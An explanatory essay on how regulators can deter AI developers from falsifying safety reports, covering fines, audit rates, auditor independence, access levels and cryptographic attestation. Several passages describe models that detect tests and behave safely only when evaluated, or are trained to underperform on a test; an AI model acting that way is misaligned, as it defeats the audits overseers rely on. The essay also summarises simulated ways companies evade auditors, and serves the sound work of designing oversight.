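The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $100 million from a false report would still be $99 million better off, even if it was certain to get caught. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, which would also have been far too low. A court might count one false report as several violations, but the penalty would exceed the gain only if the court found more than 100 violations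 and imposed the maximum for each.

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, can be large enough, depending on the size of the company:

| Annual turnover | Fine of 3% | Chance of getting caught needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $5 billion | $150 million | 67% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 33% |
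| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 7% |

The fine is probably less well suited to large companies than the table suggests, because a larger company may also gain more from an early launch. If the gain were always 1% of turnover, companies of every size would need to face a 33% chance of getting caught to be deterred. The authorities may also impose a fine much smaller than the maximum.

A regulator can in principle make up for rare checks with a higher fine. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which has the same expected cost as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The second policy costs less to enforce because it needs fewer inspections. But once the fine reaches its legal maximum, or the most the company can pay, the regulator can increase deterrence only by catching more offenders.

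Mistakes about who is guilty also weaken deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if 20% of guilty parties who come under investigation escape punishment and 5% of innocent ones are fined, deterrence falls by a quarter. Fining innocent developers reduces deterrence because it makes honesty less rewarding.

### Losing access, and personal liability

A developer that misreports to get a permit may lose the permit as well as pay a fine. *G* is then at risk along with *F*. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) works through this case, and if the costs of preparing an honest and a false report are the same, misreporting doesn't pay once

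chance of getting caught × (*F* + *G*) ≥ *G*

With a $1 million fine and a $100 million gain, the chance of getting caught still has to be 99% to deter misreporting, because a developer that is caught loses little more than its dishonest gain. If it would also lose $400 million in profit from other contracts, a 20% chance is enough. For a large developer in California, the threat of losing other business could therefore matter far more than the fine.

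This threat has two weaknesses. A developer may replace a model within months, so the model may have earned most of its money before anyone proves that the report was false. Regulators may also hesitate to shut out a company if hospitals or government agencies depend on its model, and the company will know that.

Personal liability works differently, because the person who signs a false report usually receives only a small part of the gain. Suppose a manager would earn a $1 million bonus for an on-time launch and faces a 16% chance of getting caught. A personal loss worth more than $6.25 million would deter the manager, whatever the company stood to gain. But the manager may not have $6.25 million, and the company could promise to pay the fine.

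Polinsky and Shavell point out that how the law divides a fine between a company and its employee makes no difference if the two can shift the cost by contract. A company can't serve an employee's prison sentence, so they think the threat of prison may be worthwhile where pay cuts and dismissal aren't enough to control employees. They would still use fines as far as possible first, because prison is costly to society. The threat of prison for lying wouldn't deter an executive from reporting a figure they believed but a subordinate had made look better. Requiring the person who ran the test to sign the report as well would help.

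### Why higher fines can lead to fewer checks

So far we have assumed that the regulator checks reports at a fixed rate. If the regulator can choose the rate freely, a larger fine may not reduce misreporting at all. This "paradox of penalties" was already known from older work on inspections, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds it in a model of AI oversight.

Suppose an audit costs the regulator $2 million and always uncovers a false report, which the regulator values at $20 million. Audits are worthwhile only if more than 10% of reports are false. If fewer are false, the regulator stops auditing and more developers misreport. If more are false, it audits everyone and misreporting becomes unprofitable. The outcome is stable when 10% of reports are false and the regulator audits just often enough to leave developers indifferent between honesty and lying. Doubling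 the fine halves the audit rate needed to keep them indifferent, but the share of false reports stays at 10%.

Researchers have debated whether this result holds when inspections are repeated or involve more players. A law can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, so that the regulator can't audit less often when fines go up.

The audit rate can vary between reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor that commits to a separate audit probability for each value someone might report. The auditor can also commit to a rule that adjusts those probabilities based on the overall pattern of reports. A regulator with a 95% threshold might audit reports of 95% or 96% more often than others, and more often still if suspiciously many developers reported those scores.

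### Which reports to check

Some reports don't need checking at all. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an agreement between two people, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can verify only at a cost. If they decide in advance exactly when to verify, the best agreement requires a fixed payment without verification when income is high, and verification when the person reports a low income. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, because a lender has no reason to examine the accounts of a borrower who repays in full but does need to examine those of one who claims to be unable to pay.

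Unlike the borrower, who gains by reporting bad news, an AI developer that wants a permit gains by reporting good news. The regulator should therefore concentrate its checks on reports that pass. A developer that reports 88% and accepts that it can't release its model has little reason to lie. If payment depends on improvement, though, a developer may also want to understate its first score, so the funder would have to check that score too.

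Townsend also shows that random verification can be better than a fixed rule for when to verify. If ten developers report passing scores and an audit costs $2 million, auditing all ten costs $20 million. Auditing five at random costs $10 million and may still deter misreporting, but it halves each developer's chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be twice as large. Random checks therefore make much more sense under the EU's larger fines than under California's.

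Townsend assumes that verification always reveals the truth, but an audit of an AI system may not, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

A regulator can save more money if developers report their own violations. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) propose that people who confess pay the average penalty they would have faced by keeping quiet, or slightly less. If a developer has a 16% chance of getting caught and the fine is $300 million, the expected fine is $48 million, so the regulator could offer to settle for $47 million.

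The developer then has a reason to confess, but it has almost as much reason as before to follow the rule. The regulator no longer has to investigate developers that confess, so it can catch the same number of violations with fewer audits. Hardly any developers would confess if the regulator fined them $300 million either way. If confessing removed the fine entirely, a developer could break the rule, profit from it and then confess.

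The discount should apply only to truthful reports. Kaplow and Shavell find that when people can choose among violations of different severity, the law should reserve its heaviest penalty for those who report falsely. A developer that admits to a minor fault to hide a serious one should therefore face the maximum penalty. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) shows that punishing lies helps even when the rules can't make everyone tell the truth.

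The defence contractor MORSECORP corrected its cybersecurity score only after the government had served it with a subpoena. If companies could still get a reduced penalty for coming forward after an investigation started, they would have little reason to do so earlier, so the offer should probably end at that point.

Even with lenient penalties, developers also can't report faults they don't know about. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year before the company noticed. Searching for such faults costs money, so a regulator may need to reduce penalties further for developers that look for their own violations.

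### What a check can detect

The deterrence condition depends on *d*, the chance that a check uncovers a false report, which can be low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits.

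In this example, a second audit in the same year, with a new selection of controls, would raise the yearly chance to 54%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 40%. The paper recommends better detection over more auditors because automated checks are cheap, and it may be right about cost.

For a refusal rate, detection depends mostly on the number of prompts. Suppose a developer reports 95% and an auditor runs its own test with fresh prompts of the same kind. The auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer and an 80% chance of catching a false report. The number of prompts it needs depends on the true rate:

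| True refusal rate | Prompts needed to dispute a reported 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 150 |
| 92% | About 380 |
| 93% | About 820 |
| 94% | About 3,100 |

With 150 prompts, the auditor would dispute the report if its own result was below about 92%. A test of this size can detect a gross falsehood but not a small exaggeration. Larger tests also require someone to judge thousands of answers, though software can do much of that work.

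Rare failures are harder to check for. If a model has a chance *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure, chosen to resemble real use.

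The same limit applies to anything an auditor looks for and doesn't find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for independent verification in ten AI alignment papers and found none. The true share of papers with independent verification could still be as high as 27.8%. The 3/*n* rule, a slightly different formula, gives 30%.

### Five ways to mislead an auditor

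Developers report many times, which gives them more ways to avoid detection than a single test would. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure every six months for six years. An auditor checks some of the 12 reports and sees the true figure for each one checked.

All the data are synthetic. The timetable comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but the researchers chose most of the other settings to bring out particular weaknesses. The results therefore can't show how often real companies behave this way.

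The auditor flags a report if the gap between the reported and true rates exceeds

*ε* + 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *r* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of items behind it and *ε* is any extra tolerance, which the experiments set to zero. The rule allows for chance, since an honest company that tests only a few items will often miss the true rate by several points.

The simulated company used one of five strategies. The last column of the table shows what happened when the auditor examined every third report.

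| Strategy | What the company does | When the auditor flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the value from two rounds earlier | On average, about halfway through the 12 reports |
| Drift | Adds 5 points to every report | At the first audit |
| Cherry-pick | Makes five estimates and reports the highest | Usually at the first or second audit |
| Attrition | When the true value is below 40%, cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 5 points | Never |
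| Off-audit drift | Reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds 5 points otherwise | Never |

Off-audit drift works because the company knows which rounds the auditor won't examine. Attrition works even if the auditor examines every round, because the rule is more tolerant when the sample is small.

For example, suppose a model's true refusal rate is 92% and the developer reports 95%. If the report is based on 1,000 items, the rule allows a gap of about 1.4 points, so the auditor flags the 3-point gap. With 100 items, the rule allows 4.3 points, and the same false report passes. It would pass with any sample of up to about 200 items.

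This happens even though the simulated auditor knows that the true rate is 92%. A real auditor would have only its own test results, which would add uncertainty.

### Secret schedules, larger samples and follow-up audits

Choosing the audit dates at random made no difference to off-audit drift as long as the company knew the dates in advance. When the auditor kept them secret, a company that added 5 points to every report was caught in all 30 simulated runs, on average between the second and third reports. A company that guessed the dates and reported honestly on those was also caught in every run, on average around the third report. The company escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose 4 audits from 12 rounds.

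Burnat and Davidson also tried a sample floor, which flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 items. The floor caught attrition at the first audit. In the refusal example, a developer that met the floor would face a tolerance of about 1.9 points, so the auditor would flag its 3-point exaggeration. But the floor also flags an honest company with only a few cases to report, such as the maker of a specialised medical system.

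With escalation, the auditor starts with the fifth report and examines every later one if it finds a gap of more than 4 points. Against drift, this left four inflated reports unexamined and took eight audits, while auditing every third report left eight unexamined and took four audits. Against attrition, escalation led to more audits but no formal flag, because each gap was still within the tolerance for a small sample. It also failed against off-audit drift when the company knew the dates of the initial audits, because those audits found nothing to follow up.

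More audits also mean more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, the chance of at least one false alarm in four audits is about 19%. In the simulations, a stricter cut-off reduced that chance to 6.5% or less, but the auditor took about one and a half rounds longer to flag cherry-picking.

A different pass rule could remove the advantage of a small sample. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that in safety-critical uses, the lower end of a score's confidence interval, not just the score, should have to clear the threshold. With a one-sided 95% interval, a developer that scored 96% on 300 prompts would fail a 95% threshold, because the lower end would be about 94.1%. It would need roughly 1,040 prompts to pass with the same score. Nobody has tested the full scheme, but this part seems sensible, since a developer that wants permission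 should be responsible for producing enough evidence.

Secret selection can apply to claims as well as dates. In another untested proposal, Navaie would use a lottery to choose a fixed share of high-stakes safety claims for outsiders to reproduce or try to refute. This is meant to stop a laboratory from shielding its strongest claims from checks by presenting them as less important. Authors would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that checkers could tell whether anyone had changed the evidence beforehand. To pay for some of this, Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

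A fixed timetable can also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues define a "validity period" after which auditors should revisit their findings, and say they should do so sooner if a change to the system undermines their assumptions. An annual check on a developer that releases a new version every two months would leave five of the six versions unexamined. The regulator could instead require a new check after each major change and add a few unannounced ones in between.

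### Scoring the worst version

Audits that compare a reported figure with the true one can't help if the metric is easy to game. For example, a developer could word each harmful test request in the way its model is most likely to refuse, then report the result accurately.

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study a similar problem on platforms that recommend content. A classifier gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of the items it shows is low enough. The platform can pass by replacing a harmful item with a reworded version that means the same thing but gets a lower score. In their main example, one harmful item scored 0.95 and its reworded version scored 0.15.

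The proposed fix is to group versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. The reworded item then also scores 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching.

The repair comes with a certificate, a mathematical limit on the share of harmful content that the platform can show:

true harm ≤ (measured score / *α*) + *η*

To find *α*, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. *η* is the largest error that wrong labels or wrongly grouped items could cause. In the example, *α* is 0.85 and *η* is zero, so a platform with a measured score of 0.20 can show at most 23.5% harmful content.

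The researchers then calculated what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit while keeping the measured score at 0.20 or below. With ordinary scoring, everything it showed was harmful, so true harm was 1.000. True harm fell to 0.074 with worst-case scoring and to 0.146 with scores averaged within each group. The gap was also large in 500 randomly generated examples, where the averages were 1.00 and 0.116.

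These data are synthetic too, and the researchers designed the examples so that harmful content had easily disguised versions. The certificate holds however the platform behaves, but only under conditions that may be hard to meet:

- Someone must decide which versions mean the same thing. If even one harmful version carries a harmless label, the platform could show nothing else, so a good average rate of agreement among reviewers is not enough.
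- The classifier must recognise at least one version in every harmful group. If the highest score in some group is only 0.05, the limit for a measured score of 0.20 becomes 400%, which is useless.
- The certificate covers only the published list of versions. It doesn't cover a disguise that the platform invents later.

For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to ask for each kind of forbidden help in several ways and count the request as refused only if the model refused every version. A developer would then gain nothing by choosing the wording that is easiest to refuse. But if the regulator published all the prompts, the developer could train the model on them, so the regulator might have to publish the rules for grouping prompts and keep some of the prompts secret.

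### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incidents and employees can also expose a false report, which raises the chance of detection without more audits. Suppose a false report has a 16% chance of being exposed by an audit, a 10% chance by an incident and a 20% chance by an employee. If these are independent, the combined chance is about 40%. A fine of 3% of turnover would then be enough to deter a developer with $10 billion in turnover from misreporting to gain $100 million, though it would not be enough with audits alone.

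Incident reports are useful mainly as a reason to investigate further. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and several attackers turn out to have used the model, the regulator can ask for the original test records. Bank supervisors similarly count the days on which a bank's trading losses exceed its forecast. This check is weaker for AI because developers supply many of the incident reports themselves, and a company willing to falsify a test score may also leave out an incident.

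California's public summaries contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, so a customer can't use them to tell whether a particular developer's score matches its record.

Employees can reveal what tests and incidents would not, such as four failed runs that the company never mentioned. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation (TFAIA, SB 53)* (2025), the company must give employees who report concerns monthly updates on the investigation, and must explain these rights every year to staff who work on the risks of critical safety incidents. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

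An internal channel is only as trustworthy as the managers who receive the complaints, so employees also need to be able to go to the authorities. Even then, an employee with valuable shares in the company could lose more by reporting a problem than the law can restore. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, about 18.5% of the settlement. SB 53 offers no such reward, and the same share of its maximum penalty would be only about $185,000.

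Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Contractors do much of the work of testing models and rating their answers, so they may be the first to notice a problem.

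## What makes an outside check independent and informative?

An audit deters misreporting only if the auditor reports what it finds. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

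In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a pollution audit, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. This was under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor that filed an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three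 years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
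- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

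Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap between the auditors' reports and the repeat measurements was largest for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a value just below the limit, because the plant then passes without the reading looking suspiciously low.

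Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about plants that hadn't chosen them, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audit, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution more than ten times over the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mostly where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences.

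The reform introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The evidence that pay for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but the researchers had no comparison group without bonuses.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Unless someone repeats the measurements, a better-paid auditor can still keep the money and skip the work. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business, even when someone occasionally checks.

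### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluation today works much like the old system in Gujarat, except that most of it is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually admit outside evaluators under confidential, one-off contracts. The developer can influence what the evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and some developers' safety reports don't name them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might lose access to the next model. METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's risk report in October even though Anthropic had the right to veto them, but a less established evaluator might be more cautious.

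Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be honest, particularly when there are few of them and customers would remember a bad report. But Duflo and colleagues point to recent American experience as evidence that even very concentrated audit markets don't stay reliable without a regulator watching them.

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and will presumably choose and pay the auditors themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still release several models before the auditor reports.

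Illinois has gone further with a new law that requires large frontier developers to undergo audits by independent third parties, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Companies are meant to show that their safety processes work as intended, as well as describe them. A legal duty means every large developer gets an audit, but it doesn't make the audit honest. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity.

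The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress would both rely on independent verification organisations, and the July version of FRONTIER would have had a federal official license them. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less to curb an auditor's wish to please a client. The regulator had certified the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat. The draft SAFE AI Act would avoid the commercial relationship between auditor and client by placing government evaluators inside companies.

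A regulator could copy the Gujarat reform fairly closely by charging every large developer a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list, and paying a second evaluator to repeat one test in five without warning. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because two evaluators who write their own prompts may get different refusal rates even if both are honest. The second evaluator would need to use the same kinds of prompts and the same scoring rules, and the pay formula would have to allow for chance differences.

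### Cost, scarce auditors, secrecy and capture

Companies object that audits are expensive. In Gujarat, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution control, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the benefits at $7,300. An audit of a frontier developer would cost far more, but the developer is also far larger. A $5 million audit would be 1% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful developers could lose ground to competitors if only some take part, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

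A thorough audit can take months, and that delay may be a bigger problem than the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, separately from new releases. The auditor then wouldn't have to start again with every model.

Finding enough good auditors is also hard. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked with the plants in the first year of the experiment, enough for random assignment to make a difference. If only three firms can competently audit a frontier developer, the developer will soon know all of them well. New auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for longer than a year may be better in complex fields. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for new auditors and would let a lead auditor hire specialists, for example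 in computer security.

Miles Brundage, who led that paper, is a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He launched AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI won't do much directly about the shortage because it isn't really trying to be an auditor itself, as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several of the paper's other authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and could gain from a rule that increased demand for their work. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, but governments should ask people without such an interest to review them.

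A more serious objection is that an auditor with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter version. Readers of the public version would have to trust the auditor's account of evidence they can't see, so the auditor's independence would matter even more.

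An auditor may also come to share its client's interests. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, depended heavily on a few large clients. The danger is greater in AI because there are so few frontier developers that any specialist auditor will depend on a handful of them. The remedies in Brundage and colleagues' proposal include:

- public disclosure of financial ties between auditors and developers
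- a waiting period before someone moves from an auditor to a developer, or the other way round
- standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor
- a body that checks the auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation, like the board that oversees accounting firms in the US

Central payment would help too, though whoever runs the fund may have interests of their own. The US government, for example, is a large customer of several AI developers and has said it doesn't want to hold them back. Most governments also struggle to recruit enough experts. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this keeps any one institution from controlling all AI oversight. This division of work seems sensible, but it doesn't settle who pays the auditors, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the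 developer.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor can be independent but miss most of what matters because they see very little. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 96% of harmful requests, and an auditor wants to check that figure.

With *black-box* access, an auditor can send requests to the model and read its replies. The auditor can then try harder prompts and count the refusals, but can't tell from the replies whether the developer ran other tests and discarded the results. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, often the same access any customer has.

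*Grey-box* access adds some information about how the system produced its replies, such as the model's written reasoning. The auditor might then notice that the model refused a request because it looked like a test. A few government institutes have had this kind of access, but it is still rare.

An auditor with *white-box* access can examine the model's weights. The auditor can train away the refusals to find out what the model can do without them, or use probes to look for signs of deception in its internal calculations. Developers have the most reason to fear this kind of access, because a stolen copy of the weights would work without any of the company's safeguards.

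Even with access to the weights, an auditor couldn't find the four discarded tests. The auditor also needs the company's test logs, its internal messages and private conversations with staff. Records of how the company uses its computers also help, since they can show a large training run or an internal model that nobody mentioned.

An auditor that examines only one product may assess it correctly but still draw the wrong conclusions about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". A company usually has many models, including internal ones, cheaper versions and versions for particular customers, and it may offer the best-behaved one for audit. For example, an audit confined to Anthropic's public product would have missed that biological weapons filters were disabled on its contractors' platforms.

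A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. An auditor who tests only the public service could then overestimate the system's safety, because anyone who stole the weights could bypass the refusals the auditor measured.

### Four levels of assurance

To make clear how far readers can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

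| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | One system in several versions and settings, plus a little non-public information | Claims about that system, if the developer is broadly honest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, extensive internal documents, interviews and some continuous monitoring | Claims about one or more systems and the company's wider practices, with less reliance on its word |
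| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, more monitoring and authority to look into anything | Claims about the whole company, with a better chance of finding subtle errors and deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computers and decision-making | Confidence that the company isn't hiding anything important |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They count an early METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The two highest levels aren't possible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

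In the example, an AAL-1 audit could reasonably confirm that the version under test refused 96% of a given set of prompts, but not that the company has no riskier model in internal use. An AAL-2 audit might find the discarded tests if the company had kept records of them and shared those records, but it could easily miss them if managers tried to hide them.

Brundage and colleagues advise using higher assurance levels where a company has a strong incentive to cut corners, and a permit worth $100 million creates such an incentive. But nobody can yet carry out the audits designed to detect deliberate deception, so a regulator that relies on AAL-1 or AAL-2 still needs penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report them.

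The levels are also only a proposal. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's to measure how many false claims an audit at each level would catch.

### Proving which model took the test

Cryptography can prove some of what an auditor would otherwise have to take on trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a developer that won't reveal its model and an auditor that won't reveal its test. It uses secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the computer's owner.

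1. **Fix the model.** A program turns the model's weights into a short string of characters, known as a hash, which works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. **Load the test.** The developer sends the encrypted model to the secure hardware, and the auditor sends the encrypted prompts and scoring program. Before sending anything, each of them checks a signed message from the chip that identifies the software running inside.
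3. **Run it and sign the result.** The hardware runs the test and releases only the overall score. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.
4. **Match the deployed model.** Customers use the model inside secure hardware too. The hardware compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

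Running a secret test on secure hardware would prevent a developer from testing a cautious version of its model and releasing a more permissive one, changing the score afterwards, or training the model on the test prompts in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure devices for AI chips, adds that a secret test makes it harder to train a model to underperform, or behave safely, on that test alone. If the hardware logged every run automatically, the log would also show how many times the developer had run the test.

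The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights. Filters and built-in instructions also affect what users get, and a developer can change them without touching the model.

### What the proofs cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They had to compress the model to fit it into the secure hardware. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

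Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper gives a figure of 21.7, but its price table shows that this is the extra cost of an ordinary processor without the secure hardware.

A short test would still cost little. A secure run of 300 prompts and answers totaling 150,000 tokens would cost about $9, but it would take almost 23 hours on one machine, compared with about 12 minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in security could reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five.

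Model size is a harder limit than price. Frontier models have far more than 8 billion weights and run on many processors at once, which the secure graphics processors available to the researchers in 2025 didn't support. Compression also means that the signed score is for a slightly different model. The compressed Llama answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor, though other differences in the set-up may have contributed. Compression could also change a model's refusal rate.

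Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a forged result less likely, but it would give thieves more places to steal the model from, since breaking into one system is enough.

A *zero-knowledge proof* does not require trusting a chip maker. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular result. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else about the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

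*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion weights. If each of 300 test prompts needed one such proof, the test would take 75 hours. A regulator could accept that delay before a release, but no company could produce such a proof for every answer it gives a customer. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described these proofs as too demanding for models with tens of billions of weights.

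The method is getting faster. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported that generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times are sums of the main steps, measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

In this system, the developer commits to a fingerprint of the model before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. But the scoring is narrower than in an ordinary refusal test, because it mostly measures how likely the model is to produce particular words, such as a refusal, and doesn't judge the answers the model would write freely. A model that starts with an apology and then gives harmful instructions might still score well.

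Anchuri and colleagues propose a check for everyday use that needs much less computation. The company commits to a record of the model's internal calculations for an answer, and the customer checks a few of them at random. This takes milliseconds. In experiments with a 7-billion-weight language model and some image classifiers, the method reliably detected when a company had substituted a model that behaved very differently. It might not catch a slightly altered model, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. It suits a company that answers many questions and would be penalized if caught, because a small chance of detection on each answer adds up over thousands of answers.

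### Whether the test measures safety

These methods can all prove what score a particular model got on a particular test, but not that the test measures safety.

In the toxic language test in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, only 1.78% of the prompts are jailbreak attempts, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine. The secure hardware could accurately sign the resulting toxicity rate of 2.4%, but a customer would still know very little about how the model responds to someone determined to misuse it.

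A model that recognises tests could recognise one just as easily inside secure hardware. If it refused every request there but helped with the same requests in ordinary use, the log would show a perfect score with a valid signature. The fingerprints would also match, because the same model would be running in both settings.

Someone still has to judge whether the prompts resemble what dangerous users ask and whether the scoring catches half-hearted refusals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose these measures instead of confirming results on tests the company has picked. If the prompts are secret, other researchers can't criticise them, and only the auditor and perhaps the regulator will know how demanding the test was. A developer that could choose its auditor could look for one with an easy test, and the cryptographic check would still certify the result.
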